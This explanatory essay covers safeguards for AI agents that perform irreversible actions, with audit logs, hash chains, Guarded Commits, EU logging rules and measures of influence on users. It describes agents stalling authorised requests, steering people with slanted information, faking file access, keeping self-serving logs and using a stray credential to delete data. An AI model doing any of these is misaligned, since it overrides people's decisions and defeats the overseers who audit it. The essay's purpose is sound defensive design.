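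Such a filter can enforce the authorisation rule, but it can't assure the manager that an authorised deletion will happen, because an agent can satisfy any list of forbidden actions by doing nothing. Anthropic warns that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, and tells Claude to respect people's right to make choices within their own purview, even risky ones. But Claude has to weigh autonomy alongside many other values, from privacy to the prevention of harm, so a company that wants a guarantee has to build it into the surrounding software.

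Under strict priority, Dreier's lexically prior weight, the agent first avoids violating the right as far as it can, and considers everything else only to break ties. This prevents the trade against 200 bits, but it causes trouble when the agent is uncertain. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that the reviewer's signature is genuine, and another check would make it 99.99% sure. If deleting without valid authorisation is the violation it must avoid above all, it has to run that check, however long it takes, and then the next one, so the manager never gets her deletion. The rules should therefore refer to facts that a program can settle, such as whether a signature passes a specified test, and not to the agent's confidence that everything is in order.

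A binding commitment stops the agent from breaking its promise once the person asks. The storage or messaging system holds the commitment, and the agent has no access to it. But the commitment also holds in situations nobody foresaw. If the manager's phone breaks on Wednesday and she can't withdraw, the storage system will still delete the archive on Thursday. A second way to withdraw would prevent that accident. More generally, a named human should be able to suspend execution for a short, fixed period when the withdrawal channel fails. If the agent could suspend execution itself, the commitment would no longer bind it.

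For an irreversible action, it makes sense to give the agent both a hard constraint against acting without authorisation and a binding commitment to act once authorised. If software outside the model enforces both, strict priority adds little.

### The agent's influence on the decision

With these rules in place, an agent that values open options can no longer refuse or prolong the procedure, but it can still try to get the person to withdraw. In the patient's case, the agent's total is 0 bits if she goes ahead and 20 bits if she withdraws for good. If a few discouraging remarks raise the chance of withdrawal from 5% to 10%, they raise the agent's expected total by one bit. None of the three rules forbids such remarks, and her withdrawal would be recorded as free.

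There is little research on this incentive. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham name "potential strategic manipulation of human beliefs" as a possible effect of rewarding an agent for increasing human power, meaning people's ability to reach a wide range of goals. They doubt that such manipulation is clearly undesirable, because it would occur only when it increases people's total power. That defence fails for a right to decide, because a manipulated decision is no longer fully the person's own. They also expect their agents to ask for confirmation "a suitable number of times" before an irreversible change, but the objective determines what number is suitable. Their evidence comes from analyses of simple situations and a grid-world experiment, and they call for tests with real people.

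The designer can add a fourth rule. While a request is pending, the agent may send the person nothing about it except fixed notices, answers to her questions and new facts from the records:

G (pending → (message → listed))

Here "message" means that the agent sends her something about the request, and "listed" means that what it sends is one of those types. Software can enforce this by blocking unlisted messages. The notices should use wording written before the request arose and give equal prominence to withdrawing and continuing. The agent still may not enlist the patient's relatives or the manager's colleagues. It also should not choose when a notice arrives, because a reminder just after a grandchild's visit may have a different effect from one at noon.

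An agent can also influence the facts themselves. The manager's prompt shows when someone last opened the archive. An agent that wants to keep the files could open a few of them each night to make them look in use. The storage system should therefore count only access by people, and the agent should lose access to the files once the request is pending.

A filter can recognise the type of a message but not its slant. An accurate answer to the patient's question can dwell on what she would miss, or leave out what she has already endured. The assistant also talks to her when no request is pending, and could discourage her from ever making one. It is therefore safer to also remove its incentive to influence her choice. In training, the assistant should get the same score for a request that she validly withdraws as for one that it validly carries out, and the score should not depend on the options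 she has left afterwards. It would then gain nothing from either choice. Equal scores would also give it no reason to inform her well, so the fixed notices would still have to supply the facts she needs.

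## Keeping records and checking the procedure

The procedure can fail even if a designer writes good rules and removes the agent's reasons to stall, because training may not work as intended, reviewers get tired and software has faults. To check whether the procedure still stops mistakes and lets valid decisions through, somebody needs a reliable record of each request and a way to evaluate many such records together.

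### What the log must hold

For the archive, the audit log would hold these entries:

| Entry | Archive example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The manager's words, account and time | Order system |
| Evidence shown | The exact screen, with the file count and the warning about backups | Approval service |
| Version | A fingerprint of the file list, and the version of the company's rules | Approval service |
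| Approver | The manager's account and device, and the reviewer's signature | Approval service |
| Scope and expiry | This archive, once, within 14 days | Approval service |
| Action executed | The command as it arrived, Thursday 10:15 | Storage system |
| Effects | 48,210 files and their backups deleted, nothing else changed | Storage system |

The log should also include questions, reminders, rejections and withdrawals, so that an auditor can see how the agent treated people who never got what they asked for. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence of actions rather than a single one, so a log has to preserve their order. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says such records should expose, among other problems, mismatches between approved and executed actions. By comparing entries, an auditor could see, for example, that the manager approved deleting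 one archive but the storage system deleted two.

The last column matters because an agent that writes the only record can leave things out. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes an invented case where a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent emails an attachment to a press address, and its own log contains a confirmation under a user's account. But the firm's policy requires a permission from a separate authorisation server, naming the recipient and the attachment. That server's complete log contains no such permission, which is enough to disprove the claim. For another email, the server has lost its log for the relevant hour, so the auditor can't determine whether the email was approved.

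Showing that every deletion had approval is much harder than disproving it. The company needs a complete list of deletions, recorded by a system the agent doesn't control, and has to match each deletion to an approval.

### Hash chaining

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different string. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses hashes to link log entries in a chain:

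1. The system gives each new entry the next number in sequence.
2. It computes a hash from the entry's content, its number and the hash of the previous entry.
3. It stores this hash with the entry, and the next entry builds on it.
4. To check the log, a program recomputes all the hashes from the beginning and reports the first gap or mismatch.

Suppose someone changes entry 57 so that the manager's approval covers all archives instead of one. The entry's hash no longer matches its content. If they recompute the hash, it no longer matches the one stored in entry 58. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash too, making the false log consistent. The operator should therefore regularly deposit the latest hash somewhere the operator can't alter it, such as with an outside auditor.

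A hash chain protects only recorded entries, and it can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. Zhao cites a 2026 preprint in which Dai and others planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Even a perfect log can't restore what the action destroyed. The agent gave PocketOS a detailed written account of the deletion, but customers still arrived to find no booking. A log also can't show that anyone thought about the decision. It can record that the manager had the screen open for 40 seconds and typed the archive's name, but she may have been on the phone during that time.

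### Guarded Commits

An ordinary log describes an action afterwards. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the record before the action and refuses to act if the record is inadequate. The paper notes that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved, under which policy, or how the agent reached the action. In the main example, an agent writes a change to a program, and a reviewer must approve the change before it is added to the protected code.

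When a request begins, the transaction manager fixes which version of the policy applies and which entries in the ledger, an append-only record, count as known. A validator works out from the plan which approvals each possible route to the action requires. The reviewer then sees a frozen snapshot of the evidence, such as the proposed change and its test results. The system stores this snapshot with the reviewer's identity and credentials, the time, and the version of the screen that displayed it. It records the decision in the ledger before anything happens outside the system.

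Only one small program, the commit adapter, holds the credential for the irreversible action. Just before acting, it checks four conditions:

- **Path:** the steps that actually ran form a route in the validated plan and include the approval which that route requires. An approval on a different branch doesn't count, and the language model never supplies the list of steps.
- **Policy and knowledge:** the decision relied on the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start.
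- **Artifact:** the item the adapter is about to use has the same hash as the one the reviewer approved. If the reviewer edited it, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter uses only the result.
- **Reuse:** if the system relies on an earlier decision, the context must match under strict rules and the earlier reviewer's credentials must still suffice. The system must also write a new record that points back to the original decision. If it relies on an automatic rule, that rule's own checks must pass.

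If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action.

In the archive case, the artifact would be the file list. If a colleague adds files on Wednesday, the hash changes and the manager's approval no longer works. Locking the policy version also protects her, because the company can't add another reviewer on Wednesday to an order she gave on Tuesday. A designer should switch off approval reuse for irreversible deletions, so that each approval works only once.

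The design enforces only one of the three rules for a procedural agent, the one against acting without authorisation. Someone who controls the agent can't forge an approval, but can stop an approved action from happening. The adapter retries if the outside system fails, using an identifier meant to prevent the action from happening twice, but it has no deadline, so a designer would have to add a timer that starts the deletion. The design also assumes one decision-maker per approval point, so requiring both a manager and an independent reviewer would mean extending it.

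Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system on synthetic plans and public records, but not in use. The validator made no errors on 999 synthetic plans, some with a missing approval, the wrong kind of approval, or an approval that covered only some routes. However, the researchers had written both the plans and the faults. They then converted 271,035 public records of human review into the ledger's format. For all 252,386 records that included the reviewed item, replay reproduced the stored hash. This shows that the ledger can preserve an item exactly, but not that it preserves everything the reviewer saw.

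They also used these records to estimate what would happen if the system skipped some reviews by reusing earlier decisions or applying automatic rules.

| Type of review | Records | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews where the human had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | About 38% |

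One rule let short translations from supposedly low-risk sources skip review. In about 63% of the extra reviews skipped under this rule, the human had decided differently, often by editing the text. The ledger records which rule was used to skip each review, so the researchers could trace the extra disagreements to this one. A company could use the same kind of ledger to find a bad rule and withdraw it. A disagreement doesn't always mean there was an error, though, since an editor may prefer another phrase.

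None of the public records included reviewers' credentials, so the researchers invented them to test that check. They didn't try to break into the design or compare it with an existing approval system. If the agent can find another copy of the credential, as happened at PocketOS, the adapter offers no protection.

### Logging duties in the EU

European law will require some companies to keep logs, but not to record everything listed above. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the identity of the people who verify a match under Article 14(5).

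Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop these systems or have them developed, to keep the logs they control. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the minimum period as six months. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must also keep the logs they control. They must do so for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

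| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, for example in employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas reports that these new dates apply to high-risk systems in general. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for systems built into products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that they were delayed because technical standards and national supervision were not ready in time.

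Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to, so the power to delete an archive probably doesn't make it high-risk. Zhao also points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could comply with the article and still be unable to show that the manager saw the warning about backups.

### The privacy cost

A more detailed log is better evidence that the procedure was followed, but it also exposes more private information. A full record of the patient's decision would include her request to stop treatment, the drafts she rejected, when she wrote them, and any change of mind. A relative could use it in a dispute over her will, and an insurer might want to read it. If she knows that the assistant stores every hesitation, she may not discuss the decision with it.

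*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool use, outcomes and reasoning, including plans it rejected. This makes sense for an agent that manages servers, but the patient's assistant could record anything she had told it about her family in its reasoning.

*aiAuthZ* partly solves this by encrypting sensitive content separately and erasing it after a set period, while keeping the entry and its hashes so that the chain can still be verified. The record of each decision and its outcome remains, and even "message to doctors, approved 20:34, withdrawn 20:35" reveals something about the patient. Anyone with the hash of a short message may also be able to recover the text by hashing likely wordings and comparing the results. The system should therefore mix a random secret into each hash and delete the secret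 along with the text.

The assistant should keep proof that each step took place, but keep the text of its conversations with the user only as long as somebody might dispute it. Deleting the conversations would also delete any evidence that the assistant had worn the user down. One compromise is to encrypt them with a key that the user holds, so an auditor can read them only with her permission.

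### Two rates to measure

Since no log can show that anyone thought, a company has to test whether the procedure stops mistakes:

*catch rate* = planted errors stopped ÷ errors planted

It also has to measure whether valid decisions get through:

*completion rate* = requests carried out on time ÷ informed and persistent requests

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors among ordinary deletion orders. Suppose it plants 40 over several months, using a copy of the storage system so that nobody loses any data. Reviewers know that rehearsals take place, but not when. They stop 6 of the 40 errors, a catch rate of 15%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 29%, but even at 29%, reviewers would miss most errors.

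The company can learn more by sorting the errors by kind:

| Planted error | Planted | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The order names the wrong archive | 10 | 4 |
| The deletion also destroys the backups | 10 | 1 |
| The manager lacks authority over the files | 10 | 1 |
| The files changed after she approved | 10 | 0 |

The last two kinds of error don't need human attention, because software can check a register of who may delete what and compare hashes as the commit adapter does. If it caught all 20 of those errors, the catch rate would rise to 25 of 40, or 62.5%, even if the reviewers did no better. The company could then concentrate on the backup warning, which people evidently miss.

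Every planted error has to be a defect in the decision itself, such as a wrong target or a missing fact. If the company planted valid but unwise orders and praised reviewers for stopping them, it would train the reviewers to veto.

Suppose another company measures its completion rate on 30 requests. In each case, the person had the standing to decide, had seen the relevant facts, and still wanted the action when an independent interviewer asked later, and no narrow ground for refusal applied. The company carried out 4 of the 30 on time, or 13%, with a plausible range of 5% to 30%. The procedure is therefore a veto, even if nobody at the company meant to refuse.

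| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Carried out on time | 4 |
| Deadline passed without an answer | 10 |
| Person gave up after repeated requests to reconsider | 9 |
| Reviewer refused without a permitted ground | 5 |
| Authorised, but never carried out | 2 |

The company can easily make this result look better by accident. Its log probably lists the nine people who gave up as voluntary withdrawals. Without them, the rate is 4 of 21, or 19%. If the company also excludes the ten expired requests as abandoned, the rate is 4 of 11, or 36%. Someone independent of the team that runs the agent should therefore contact people whose requests were withdrawn or expired and ask whether they still want the action. If a patient has since died or lost capacity, the interviewer has to rely on the patient's last clear statement.

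Neither the catch rate nor the completion rate means much alone. A procedure that stops every request catches all the mistaken ones but completes none of the valid ones. One that stops 85% of requests at random would catch about 85% of the mistaken ones but complete only about 15% of the valid ones. When the two rates add up to about 100%, the procedure does no better than chance at telling mistaken requests from valid ones.

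The completion rate should be close to 100%, because the rules guarantee that an authorised request will go ahead, and the company should be able to explain every exception. The catch rate has no natural target, but the company can enter it as *c* in the earlier cost test to see whether the step is still worth its cost.

A hospital may receive too few requests for a percentage to be meaningful, so it should examine every request that didn't go through. It can rehearse the procedure with staff playing patients, but nobody should deliberately add an error to a real patient's request.

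### Warning signs and repairs

It can take months to collect enough cases for either rate, but the log may show signs of trouble within days.

| Sign | What it suggests | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals within two seconds | Formality | Remove prompts for reversible actions and put the main consequence first |
| A reviewer who has never objected | Formality | Plant errors in that reviewer's cases and check the workload |
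| Repeated requests to reconsider | Veto | Have software block a second confirmation unless the facts have changed |
| Expired deadlines | Veto | Pass the request to a substitute automatically and hire more reviewers if it keeps happening |
| Refusals without a permitted ground | Veto | Reject the form until the reviewer names the step that failed |
| One-sided information | Either | Replace the agent's wording with fixed notices based on the records |

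An auditor can use these signs to decide where to look, but they aren't conclusive. Nobody can read the archive prompt in two seconds, but a manager who approves it that quickly may have checked everything beforehand. Making her wait 20 seconds before the button works would prevent quick approvals without making anyone read the prompt. A reviewer who has never objected may have seen only valid requests.

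An agent that gives one-sided information can turn a procedure into a formality or a veto, depending on which side it leaves out. An auditor can test for this with pairs of invented requests that differ only in what the person wants. Suppose one manager wants to delete an archive and another wants to keep an identical one. If the agent tells the first manager about seven risks of deleting it but doesn't tell the second about storage costs, a possible leak of personal data, or any other risk of keeping it, its information is slanted.

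After any repair, the company should measure both rates again. A longer delay might catch more errors, for example, but also cause more valid requests to expire.

### Measuring influence on decisions

An agent can also change someone's mind in a single conversation, without a missed deadline or a second prompt. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025.

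Some researchers measure disempowerment by the options a person loses, counted in bits. Under another definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. If an assistant exaggerates a patient's chance of recovery, the patient keeps all her options, but her false belief counts as a loss under the second definition.

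It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three kinds of distortion and for risk factors such as the user's vulnerability. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, it also checked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or action based on a false belief. The researchers used software to group and summarise similar cases so that they didn't have to read private conversations.

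| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% |

The rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% in health care and under 1% in software development. On these figures, the patient's assistant needs closer monitoring than the agent that manages the archive. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me". An assistant that drafts a message about ending treatment could cause the same regret, with far worse consequences.

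Satisfaction ratings would be a poor way to detect this. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowering potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Users who showed signs of having acted against their values gave fewer positive ratings than average, but those who had adopted distorted beliefs gave more, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Disempowering potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

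The percentages are rough. The rating model came within one level of human raters over 95% of the time, but one level is the difference between "moderate" and "severe". The screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The study covers one company's product, its first two authors work there, and a Claude model did the rating, although others can repeat the work elsewhere using the published instructions. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation and couldn't detect regret that someone never mentioned to Claude, so the figures for actual harm are probably too low.

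A company could apply a similar scale to conversations held while a request is pending, and have human raters check a sample. The raters should not know whether the person went ahead, or they may read manipulation into every withdrawal. Interviewing people some weeks later, whether they went ahead or withdrew, would reveal regret that does not appear in the transcripts.

Ratings still can't show whether the agent caused a decision. To find out, the company needs a randomised trial, which Sharma and colleagues also recommend. Suppose 200 managers order deletions. Half of them, chosen at random, receive only the fixed notices, and the other half can also ask the agent questions. If 12 managers in the first group withdraw their orders and 24 in the second group do, talking to the agent probably increased withdrawals, though the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 22 percentage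 points.

The increase may be due to manipulation, or the agent may have told managers something true and important. Auditors would have to read its answers to find out. If the managers who withdrew had learned a fact missing from the notices, the company should add it. If the agent had only described the same facts more gloomily, the company should restrict what it may say.
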